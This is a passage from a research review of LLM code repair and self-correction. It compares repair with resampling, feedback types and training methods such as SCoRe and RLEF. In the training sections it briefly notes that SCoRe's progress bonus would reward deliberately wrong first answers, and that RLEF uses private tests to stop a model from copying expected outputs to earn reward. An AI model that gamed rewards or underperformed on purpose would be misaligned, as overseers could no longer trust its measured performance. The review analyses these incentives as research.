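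The second is that some first drafts failed because of the software around the model, so a large repair gain can be a sign of a badly built first step. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval partly because its reasoning text sometimes got mixed up with its code, which lowered its starting score. When Arimbur turned on Qwen3's reasoning mode, the first-draft score fell from 87.8% to 75.0% because reasoning text ended up in the program. The repair gain rose from 4.9 to 14.0 points, but the final score fell from 92.7% to 89.0%.

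The repair rate depended heavily on the type of error. On HumanEval, the loop repaired about 77% of name errors, where a program refers to something it never defined, and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of assertion errors, where the program runs but gives a wrong answer. Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, found a similar order on harder problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming interviews. In Python, 83% of crashes led to a better program in the next round, compared with 34% of wrong answers and 19% of programs that ran too slowly. They counted any rise in the number of tests passed as a fix, so the rates for complete repairs would be lower. A crash usually comes with a message that identifies the faulty line, whereas a slow program may need a different algorithm.

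Arimbur also compared repair with resampling for four of the models, using five attempts for each method on HumanEval:

| Model | Solved by repair | Solved by resampling | Tokens for repair | Tokens for resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

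Arimbur concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens and becomes more competitive as models improve. The token comparison is weak because repair stopped at the first passing program, while resampling always generated five samples for each of the 164 problems, or 820 programs in total. Llama 3.3 70B used about 280 tokens per sample. If resampling had also stopped at the first passing program, and its first samples had passed as often as the first drafts in the repair run, it would have needed between 237 and 276 samples with this model. That is roughly 65,000 to 80,000 tokens, which is less than repair used.

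The difference in problems solved is small too. Repair solved four more problems than resampling with Llama 3.3 70B, six more with Scout, the same number with Qwen3 and five fewer with the 8B model. When Arimbur ran the 70B model three times with the same first prompt, its first-draft score ranged from 81.1% to 84.1%, a spread of five problems. The two methods also used different randomness settings, with repair always taking the model's most likely output and resampling drawing more varied ones.

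Other studies still give some support to the suggestion that repair suits stronger models. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, found that resampling beat repair for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and tied with it at 7 billion. Olausson and colleagues had earlier found that repair helped GPT-4 on APPS but mostly did not help GPT-3.5. But the newest models in these budget-matched comparisons date from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed only six HumanEval problems after repair, so that benchmark could hardly separate the methods for stronger models.

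Harder problems leave more room for improvement, but Arimbur ran only a small pilot on them, with four models and 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems chosen so that models are unlikely to have seen them in training. After repair, Scout's score rose from 6% to 14%, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 each solved one more problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0% to 16%, but its first drafts had failed partly because the problems required a particular format for input and output. The pilot did not include resampling.

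### Why later rounds repair less

Adnan and Kuhn studied the fall in repair rates with 18 models on HumanEval. They fitted this curve to each model's results:

E(t) = E₀ · e^(−λt)

Here t is the number of debugging attempts, E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt t, and λ is the rate of decay. Effectiveness halves after ln 2/λ attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model with λ = 0.46, effectiveness falls by 60% after two attempts and 75% after three. For Microsoft's Phi-4, with λ = 0.77, it falls by 78% after two. Adnan and Kuhn report that most models lose 60–80% of their initial effectiveness within two or three attempts.

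The curve fitted very well for 13 models and poorly for three, including GPT-4. A good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because each curve has only about six points and many falling curves would match them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no curve because it solved 93.9% of the problems with its first drafts and the rest within two attempts.

The starting point also makes the loss look larger than it is. Adnan and Kuhn define E₀ as the share of problems solved by the first draft. The first step down the curve therefore compares success on all the problems with success on the ones the first draft failed, which are harder on average. This selection effect, described in the previous section, continues in every later round.

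Arimbur's counts show the repair rate without that first step. Added together, the seven models failed 229 times on their first drafts for HumanEval. The four rounds went as follows:

| Repair round | Failures at the start | Repaired | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 78 | 34% |
| 2 | 151 | 21 | 14% |
| 3 | 130 | 16 | 12% |
| 4 | 114 | 4 | 4% |

One visible change in this pool is that Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, accounts for 24% of the failures in the first round and 34% in the fourth.

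Selection could account for the whole decline here. Suppose each failure has its own chance of repair, which stays the same in every round, and these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The curve that matches the first two rounds predicts 19 repairs in the third and fourth rounds together, and the actual number was 20. The predictions for the separate rounds are less accurate (11 and 8, compared with an actual 16 and 4), but with counts this small the difference could be chance.

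Resampling, where only selection can cause a decline, provides another check. Verma's gains faded after about two rounds there as well as under repair.

Adnan and Kuhn's second experiment gives some evidence that the failed session also hurts later attempts. They allowed nine models six attempts per problem. Partway through, they cleared the conversation and gave the model only the original problem again. One version did this when the model's decay curve had fallen by 50%, and the other when it had fallen by 80%.

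| Model | No restart | Restart at 50% loss | Restart at 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 66.5% | 72.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
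| Devstral 24B | 94.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |

All nine models did better with the later restart, and seven did better with the earlier one. The restarts did not need extra tokens. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, for example, used about 89,000 on average with a restart and 108,000 without one. The restarted and continued sessions faced the same kind of unsolved problems, so selection does not explain these gains. A fresh attempt must have had a better chance of solving those problems than another revision.

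The experiment does not show that the models became worse at debugging as they went on. The researchers did not test a version that restarted every time, and a fresh attempt may have been the better choice from the first failure. This is plausible for Llama 3.1 8B, which gained the most, because resampling also beat repair for that model in Arimbur's test. For the four models that already solved 89% or more of the problems, the change ranged from one fewer problem solved to five more, so the case for restarting is strongest for the weaker models.

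Models trained to reason at length before answering may keep improving over more rounds. Zhang and Kothari gave four models up to ten attempts at 32 LeetCode problems, 26 rated hard. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, kept solving more problems over many rounds, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini often stopped improving after one or two. DeepSeek-R1 solved 69% of the problems in Python within ten attempts, after solving none of them in an earlier single-attempt test.

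Some of that rise would have happened without any feedback. The researchers chose these problems because the models had often failed them, so the set includes problems that a model failed by chance and could solve on another try. They did not measure this effect with a resampling baseline. Long loops also got stuck. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1 submitted ten Java programs that all ran too slowly, and nine of them passed the same 99.56% of the tests.

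### Choosing between a repair and a restart

Neither repair nor resampling always works better, so a system can choose between them as it runs. *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces REx, a method that makes this choice before every call to the model. REx keeps all the programs generated so far, plus a blank one, and chooses one for the model to revise. Revising the blank program means writing a new draft.

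For each program, REx estimates the chance that one more revision will solve the problem. The estimate depends on h, the share of tests the program passes, and N, the number of failed revisions it has already had. REx represents its uncertainty about that chance with the distribution

Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h) + N)

which has the average (1 + C·h) / (2 + C + N). The constant C sets how much weight the test results carry. REx draws a random number from each program's distribution and revises the program with the highest draw. This technique, Thompson sampling, usually picks the most promising option but sometimes tries others.

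With C = 20, a new program that passes 80% of the tests has an average of 77%, and one that passes 40% has an average of 41%, so the better program gets most of the early revisions. Each failed revision lowers its average, to 53% after ten failures and just under 41% after 20, when REx is about equally likely to revise the other program. Because the draws are random, REx sometimes switches sooner, which helps when a program passes most tests but uses an approach that can never pass them all.

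Tang and colleagues tested REx mainly with GPT-4 on APPS, 40 visual puzzles and 38 software verification tasks. Each verification task is to find a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats and is needed to prove the program correct. The researchers compared REx with three fixed rules: always revising the program that passes the most tests, expanding the tree level by level, or writing a set number of drafts and revising each in turn.

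On the competition problems in APPS, REx needed about half as many calls as the best earlier method, but it saved no calls on the introductory ones. On the loop invariants, it needed between a fifth and a half as many calls as the best earlier method. On the puzzles, the alternatives needed 1.1 to 1.6 times as many calls as REx. With a large budget, up to 300 calls per problem on APPS and the loop invariants, REx usually solved only modestly more problems than the alternatives, so its main benefit was that it needed fewer calls. All three fixed rules included repair, so these figures do not compare REx with resampling alone.

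The experiments also complicate the advice from Olausson and colleagues to write many first drafts. Among the methods that set the number of drafts in advance, more drafts worked better on the puzzles and loop invariants, but fewer worked better on APPS, the benchmark Olausson and colleagues used. One likely reason for the different result on APPS is that these methods can revise a revision many times, whereas Olausson and colleagues allowed only one round of revision. REx does not require setting the number of drafts in advance.

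REx chooses which program to revise using only the number of tests each program passes and the number of failed revisions, so it treats two programs that match on both counts alike, even if one has a typing error and the other has the wrong algorithm. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) introduces CodeTriage, which learns to rank proposed repairs from the current program and the content of each edit. CodeTriage changes only the order in which the system pursues repairs and leaves the model that proposes them unchanged. Tang and colleagues expected such methods to have limited effect on the hardest problems, where they thought progress was more likely to come from better models.

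## Experiments on what the feedback must contain

A repair prompt usually combines the failed program, the verdict, an error message or failing test, and an instruction to try again. Comparing repair with resampling shows whether the whole prompt is worth the compute it uses, but not which parts help. Other experiments change one part at a time, or change the source of the feedback, which can be the model itself, tests the model has written, or a check the model doesn't control.

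### The model's own judgement

In 2023 several groups reported that language models could correct their own reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced much of this success to outside help. The researchers asked a model a question, had it review its answer, then asked the question again with the review in the prompt. After two rounds, all four models tested were less accurate than at the start on both school mathematics problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions. The researchers also ran a version in which they used the benchmark's correct answers to decide when to stop.

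| Model and task | First answer | Two rounds, own judgement | Correct answers decide when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Stopping once an answer was correct kept the models from changing it to a wrong one, which is equivalent to setting CL to 1 in the two-state model described earlier. On a multiple-choice test, a request to try again also rules out one option. Reflexion's gains on reasoning questions had depended on correct answers in the same way.

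Self-Refine improved results on a constrained writing task, but its feedback prompt gave fuller instructions than its first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

These models came before reasoning models, which often recheck their work before answering. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They divided each response where the model first reached an answer. The text after that point made up 17–48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Over 90% of the rechecks left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

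This count leaves out any mistakes the models corrected before reaching a first answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) planted errors partway through models' reasoning and found that a range of open-weight models could recover from them, including models without special training for long reasoning. A model may therefore correct mistakes as it reasons even if it rarely changes a finished answer.

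An explicit request to revise works better when the answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* on satisfiability problems (SAT), where the model must set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula comes out true. Finding values that work can be very hard, but checking them only requires going through the formula. The table compares SAT with expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

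| Model | SAT, before and after revision | Right to wrong | HLE, before and after revision | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 6.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 0.0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 0.4% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 0.4% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (SAT), 2.5 Pro (HLE) | 97.0% → 100% | 0.0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 9.3% |

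The "right to wrong" columns give shares of all questions. On HLE, the first four models abandoned more than half of their right answers, which suggests that many of those had been guesses. They still gained more right answers than they lost because they had far more wrong answers to change. The study did not compare revision with a fresh attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

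The more accurate a model's first answers are, the fewer wrong answers revision can fix and the more right answers it can spoil. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured the share of wrong answers that revision fixes (the fix rate, or CS in the two-state model) and the share of right answers that it spoils (the spoil rate, or 1 − CL). If a model starts at 50% accuracy, revision helps as long as the fix rate exceeds the spoil rate, but at 95% the fix rate must be more than 19 times the spoil rate. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft reasoning model, first answered 1,220 of 1,319 school mathematics problems correctly. Revision fixed 27% of its wrong answers and spoiled 2.5% of its right ones, which left it with four fewer right answers. About half of its first responses hit a length limit, so the result may not hold for a model that can finish its reasoning.

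Zhang tested 29 open-weight models and found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Some gains were large. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17% to 43% on the mathematics problems, but its starting score is suspiciously low, since the older Llama 2 70B scored 62% on the same benchmark in Huang and colleagues' tests. Zhang's software marked answers it could not read as wrong, so some of Llama's apparent corrections may only have fixed the formatting.

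*The Calibration Floor* (2026) measured this effect, mainly in models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers extracted a readable answer from reasoning the model had already written, without letting it reconsider. This extraction closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent gain from self-correction and the gain from real changes in content.

### Tests the model writes itself

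If a programming task has no tests, the model can write some. Running them shows what the code actually outputs, but the expected outputs are still the model's guesses. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four models write ten tests for each problem and compared two ways of using them.

In post-execution debugging, the software compares the program's output with the expected output. If they differ, it tells the model that the program is wrong, and in some cases also gives it the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. During in-execution debugging, the model sees the test input and the values of the program's variables after each block of code, but not the expected output or whether the program passed. It has to judge whether the values make sense.

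The table shows HumanEval scores after two rounds. The final scoring used an enlarged set of tests. For comparison, one column shows post-execution debugging with tests from the benchmark.

| Model | First program | Benchmark's tests, with details | Own tests, verdict only | Own tests, with details | Variable values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
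| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 69.5% | 67.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 82.3% |

Detailed feedback improved every model when it came from the benchmark's tests but made every model worse when it came from the models' own tests. There, the details did more damage than the bare verdict, because a wrong expected output gives the model a wrong result to aim for, while a wrong verdict only prompts it to look again. In one case, GPT-4o had written a correct program, but its own test expected 1 where the right answer was 4. The model changed its correct reading of the problem to satisfy the test. When it saw only the variable values, it kept the program.

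Between 85% and 90% of the expected outputs for HumanEval were right, but one error is enough to make a test suite reject a correct program, and only 44–59% of the ten-test suites were free of errors. GPT-4o's first programs passed the original HumanEval tests on 92% of the problems, leaving only 8% with a wrong program to fix, while 41% of its suites contained an error. Even if every wrong program had a faulty suite, about a third of the problems would still pair a correct program with a faulty suite. Writing more tests did not help. When GPT-4o wrote 20 tests per problem, the share of error-free suites fell from 59% to 48%.

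Harder problems shift this balance because more of the rejected programs really are wrong. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o rose from 46.0% to 49.1% with verdicts from its own tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still fell from 55.8% to 49.3% when it saw the details, mostly because it broke correct solutions to easy and medium problems.

Feedback containing variable values raised all four models' LiveCodeBench scores, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points, or two to seven of the 450 problems. This method both removes the false expected output and adds information about the program's execution, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes. On HumanEval, scores stayed within two points of those of the first programs, so the main benefit there seems to be that the method avoids making programs worse. This experiment had no resampling baseline either.

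### A placebo test of outside results

Results from independent tests avoid the false targets, but most experiments present them together with the failed code and an instruction to retry. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) used a placebo to separate the effects of these parts. The study tested three code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on problems from HumanEval and MBPP. It included only the 290 problem-model pairs in which none of eight earlier programs had passed the visible tests.

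For each kind of prompt, the model wrote four new programs per case, one per round. A case counted as solved if at least one program passed both the visible tests and a set of hidden ones. The "failed tests" in the table are up to six visible tests that the earlier program got wrong. The placebo replaced them with the same number of bullet points of general advice.

| Added to the problem statement | Cases solved, out of 290 |
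|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 26 |
| Retry instruction | 23 |
| Failed tests | 15 |
| Failed code and retry instruction | 8 |
| Failed code, retry instruction and placebo | 11 |
| Failed code, retry instruction and failed tests | 26 |

Showing the failed code without the test results lowered performance the most. Resampling solved 18 more cases than this prompt did, with 25 that only resampling solved and 7 that only this prompt solved. With the retry instruction alone, the model solved only three fewer cases than with resampling, which could be chance. The drop therefore came from the failed code or the longer prompt, and the experiment could not separate the two.

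Copying is one possible explanation. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues, 2026) summarises Gumaan's study of models that call software tools and have up to 1.7 billion parameters. When the prompt contained a failed call, the probability that the model would repeat it rose from 6% to 54%. Replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of this repetition.

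Adding the failed tests to the failed code solved a net 18 more cases than the code alone and 15 more than the placebo. The comparison with the placebo is more informative because both prompts had the same code, instruction, layout and number of bullet points. It links the gain to the test results, although the two texts still differed in length and wording. In a separate sample of 60 cases, however, the placebo solved two more cases than the failed tests did. That sample was too small to overturn the main result, but it makes the result less certain.

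Giving the model its failed code and the failed tests only tied with resampling. Each method solved 26 cases, including 20 that the other missed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4.4 to +4.4 percentage points, or about 13 cases in either direction, so one method could still be moderately better.

This result may not hold for large models. A failed test helps only if the model can work out what caused the failure, and a model with a billion parameters may not be able to. Olausson and colleagues found that better explanations from people or stronger models greatly improved repair, and in Verma's tests resampling lost its advantage at 7 billion parameters.

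The failed programs were also unusually poor. In 159 of the 290 cases, the best earlier program had not passed a single visible test, so there was little worth keeping. Resampling solved eight more of these cases than repair with failed tests. Among the 109 cases where the best program passed at least a third of the tests, repair solved ten more than resampling. İşcan noticed this pattern only after the main experiment and then ran a new test on 69 such cases. Repair solved six more than resampling, a difference that could be chance, and only one more than the placebo. These results from small models therefore give little support to the theory that repair works best on nearly correct programs, but stronger models may make better use of such programs.

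The tasks were also short Python functions fully described in the prompt, so the models could learn less from running the code than in a larger project.

### Traces, fault locations and valid alternatives

A failing test shows that a program is wrong, but more detailed feedback can show what happened inside it. On the same 69 cases, İşcan tried a record of each failure that included the observed and expected values, their differences and any crashes. This feedback led to three more solved cases than resampling and one more than its placebo, so it had no clear benefit. Together with the small gains from variable values in the 2025 study, this result is weak evidence that detailed traces help. Neither experiment used a recent large model.

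Telling a model where it made a mistake has better support in reasoning tasks. *AhaPro* (2026) cites Tyen and colleagues (2024), who found that models correct their reasoning better when told where the error is.

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested location along with other details in 50 simple text adventure games. The model had to submit a plan of up to four commands, such as going east and taking a spork from a chest. If the game rejected a command or the plan did not win, the model could try again, with a limit of four calls in total. The researchers compared four kinds of feedback:

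| Feedback after a failed plan | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Games won, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 28% | 16% |
| Location and rejected command | 36% | 18% |
| Location, rejected command and valid alternatives, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same information in labelled fields | 72% | 58% |

Adding the list of valid commands to the labelled fields raised success by 36 points for Qwen and 40 for Llama. It hardly mattered whether the same information was presented in prose or in fields. The experiment provides less evidence about the value of locating the error, because the original error message already gave the number of the rejected command and the prompt included the rejected plan.

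Better feedback also made extra attempts more useful. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen won 4 with the original error messages, whether it had four calls or eight. With the full feedback, it won 8 games with two calls, 11 with four calls and 12 with eight calls.

This large effect may not carry over to programming. The game listed up to 12 commands that would work at that moment, which revealed the state of the game and left the model with few choices. A failing software test can rarely list the valid alternatives. Ray and Goyal also tried 15 HumanEval problems with one visible test each. Qwen passed every visible test on its first attempt, so the loop never sent feedback, even though one program later failed the hidden tests.

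A second model can critique a program in more detail when the tests cannot. In *SCOPE*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) further trained a theorem-proving model to criticise code. This critic lists what the program should achieve, where the draft falls short and which unusual inputs to check. A separate coding model then revises the program. On 175 LiveCodeBench problems, the coding model solved 20.6% with a single program, 33.1% with Self-Refine, 36.6% with Reflexion and 39.4% with SCOPE.

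SCOPE's repairs were also somewhat more precise. On a second benchmark, its successful repairs changed a median of 28 lines, compared with 35 for Reflexion. Eight of its 19 successful repairs were within 20 lines of the fault, compared with 5 of 16 for Reflexion.

The experiment doesn't show that the structure of the feedback caused these differences, because SCOPE and Reflexion used different critic models and only SCOPE's had special training. Before that training, SCOPE solved 64 LiveCodeBench problems, the same number as Reflexion, and afterward it solved five more. The training used earlier versions of LiveCodeBench, although SCOPE also did better than Reflexion on the second benchmark. Without feedback, the coding model wrote only one program per problem, so the study doesn't show whether resampling would have worked as well as feedback.

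Feedback can also be wrong because the verifier is wrong. Bozoğlan and colleagues recorded 8,199 runs of an agent that answers questions about databases, using 39 open-weight models and one commercial model. The server checked each request and could refuse it. In 1,590 of the 2,100 failures that the researchers analysed, the model had already started the task and used at least one tool.

The researchers found that the server required a field for one tool, disallowed it for a related tool, and then failed the run because the field was missing. Five changes to the server, with no change to the models or their prompts, raised the scores of six models by 6 to 21 runs out of 30. Better feedback explains only part of this gain, because the repaired server could also accept complete tool calls that some models had written as ordinary text, which the old server had missed.

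## Experiments that train models to repair their own work

The experiments so far changed the prompt but not the model's weights. Training can change how well a model repairs its work, but ordinary training data contain few examples of repair. Ding, Min and colleagues point out in *CYCLE* (2024) that models learn to program mostly from finished code, and that public collections rarely keep a failed version with its error message and fix. When they asked two small open models to revise programs that had failed HumanEval's tests, CodeGen returned an exact copy of the failed program in 42.2% of cases and StarCoder in 64.8%.

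The main training experiments date from 2024 and used models that are now outdated, but they still show what different kinds of training change.

### Training on corrected mistakes

The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of the desired output. Ding and colleagues generated the examples automatically by having a model attempt problems that came with tests and a reference solution. Each failure became an example, with the problem, the faulty program and the test results as input and the reference solution as the target. The model tended to learn to copy the faulty program as a shortcut, so they hid parts of that program during training. They also mixed in ordinary code-writing examples to keep first drafts from getting worse. Across four models with 350 million to 3 billion parameters, scores rose by up to 63.5% in relative terms.

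In *LeDex*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) added explanations to the training data. They collected 40,780 wrong programs from StarCoder and Code Llama, had GPT-3.5 explain and revise them, and kept only the 13,735 revisions that passed the tests, along with their explanations. Each training example included the wrong program, but they did not train the model to reproduce it, because that would have taught it to write the bug as well as the fix.

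A second stage used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score for a revision combined the share of tests it passed with its similarity to known correct revisions. Explanations scored higher the more they resembled ones that had led to working fixes.

The table shows results on HumanEval. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of failed drafts that one revision fixed.

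| Model | Training | First draft | After one revision | Failed drafts fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 15B | None | 30.3% | 34.0% | 5% |
| StarCoder 15B | Supervised | 35.1% | 47.4% | 19% |
| StarCoder 15B | Supervised, then reinforcement | 39.5% | 51.7% | 20% |
| Code Llama 13B | None | 37.1% | 45.9% | 14% |
| Code Llama 13B | Supervised | 41.7% | 57.8% | 28% |
| Code Llama 13B | Supervised, then reinforcement | 45.5% | 61.7% | 30% |

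Supervised training at least doubled the share of failures that the models could fix. Reinforcement learning then raised the final scores by about four points, mostly by improving the first drafts, whose scores rose by about the same amount. This stage may have improved repair slightly more than the last column suggests, because the failures that remain after better first drafts are harder to fix.

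### How imitation goes wrong

Imitating corrections can also teach a model to change too much or nothing at all. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) studied this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The model answered each problem and was then asked to correct any error, without being told whether there was one.

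The researchers built supervised examples in two ways. STaR, an existing method, keeps the model's own transcripts in which it corrected a wrong first answer. Pair-SFT joins a wrong answer to a separately generated correct answer to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. The last row of the table shows their own method, SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning.

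| Training | First answer | Second answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

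STaR's examples always start with a wrong answer, so they never show the model when to leave an answer alone. After this training, the model spoiled even more right answers than before. By contrast, when Pair-SFT also included examples in which a right answer stays right, revision no longer changed whether any answer was right. The fine-tuned models generally made very small edits or none.

Another problem is that the mistakes in the examples come from the model before training, and its mistakes change as it trains. During Pair-SFT training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

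### Rewarding the correction

Reinforcement learning avoids outdated examples because the model keeps generating new attempts as it trains. However, Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning also taught the model to stop revising. A model can earn the full reward on its training problems by getting the first answer right and repeating it. The first and second answers both became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow.

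SCoRe tries to prevent this in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and heavily penalises any change in how the model writes its first one, so the model can do better only by revising better. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. If r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward is

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The researchers recommend setting α above 1. With α = 2, two right answers earn 2, a right answer followed by a wrong one earns −1, and a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3. By this formula alone, a model could earn the most by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. There is no sign that this happened on MATH, where first answers were 60.0% accurate with or without the bonus. The bonus raised the repair gain from 2.6 to 4.4 points, and leaving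 out the first stage reduced it to 2.2.

Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. The untrained model lost 11.2 points when it revised its answers, while the trained model gained 4.4. Of the improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. A loop that stops when the tests pass protects right answers without any training, so most of this improvement would add little in such a loop.

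The result on code is better evidence that training can improve repair. Gemini 1.0 Pro was trained on MBPP and then revised its HumanEval programs without seeing any tests. Training raised the share of problems that revision fixed from 7.9% to 15.2%. The score after revision rose from 56.7% to 64.6%, even though the first drafts solved two fewer problems than before training.

SCoRe also did well on mathematics in a comparison that allowed 32 answers per problem. A majority vote among 32 fresh answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 fresh answers and revising each once raised it by 10.5 points. The researchers trained the model for only one round of revision, so later rounds may help less.

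In *Recursive Introspection*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models on longer sequences of attempts. In their method, RISE, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and the researchers pair each attempt with a better follow-up, either from a stronger model or from the best of 16 new samples from the model itself. The model trains on these follow-ups, with more weight on those that score above the average for their problem. The process can repeat with the newly trained model.

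The table compares five fresh answers with five successive ones on school mathematics problems. A majority vote chose the final answer in both cases, so the model did not need a verifier.

| Model | Source of better answers | First answer | Vote among five fresh answers | Vote among five successive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stronger model | 37.3% | 51.0% | 55.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Stronger model | 35.3% | 50.6% | 59.2% |
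| Mistral 7B | Itself | 36.8% | 44.4% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Itself | 65.6% | 80.7% | 73.8% |

Revision beat fresh answers only when a stronger model supplied the corrections. Qu and colleagues ran just one round of self-taught training and expected that revision would need more rounds to overtake fresh answers. Much of Llama 2's improvement also came before the main training, when a preliminary stage of imitating a stronger model raised its first-answer accuracy from 10.5% to 32.9%.

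### Training with test results in the loop

SCoRe and RISE mostly taught models to revise without outside information. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained models in a repair loop that ran their code. Llama 3.1 models had up to three attempts at each problem from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming tasks. After each failure, the model received error messages and results from public tests. The loop ended when the program passed the public tests or the attempts ran out, and the final program also had to pass private tests.

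The model earned +1 if its final program passed every test and −1 otherwise, with a penalty of 0.2 for any response that did not contain valid code. The private tests kept it from earning the reward by copying expected outputs from the feedback. The following comparison allows three programs per problem in both columns:

| Model | Independent attempts | Repair loop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 10.5% |
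| Llama 3.1 8B after RLEF | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B after RLEF | 30.3% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 24.3% |

Before training, the loop did little or no better than fresh attempts. After training, it did clearly better for both Llama models. Fine-tuning the 70B model to imitate its own successful transcripts did not have this effect; the model solved 27.2% of the problems in the loop, about the same as before.

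A model can also do better in a loop because it has become a better programmer. To measure this, Gehring and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to single attempts. In the loop, the resulting 70B model solved 32.9% of the problems, up from 27.5% without training. The model trained in the loop solved 40.1%, so more than half of the total improvement depended on practice with several attempts and feedback.

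They also replaced the test results with results from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. The trained models then repaired far fewer programs, and the drop grew with the number of attempts, which shows that the models were using the content of the feedback. However, the chance that at least one of ten runs would succeed fell only slightly. Even with useless feedback, the trained models produced varied programs, some of them correct, whereas the untrained models often submitted the same program again. The trained loop therefore combined real repair with something close to resampling.

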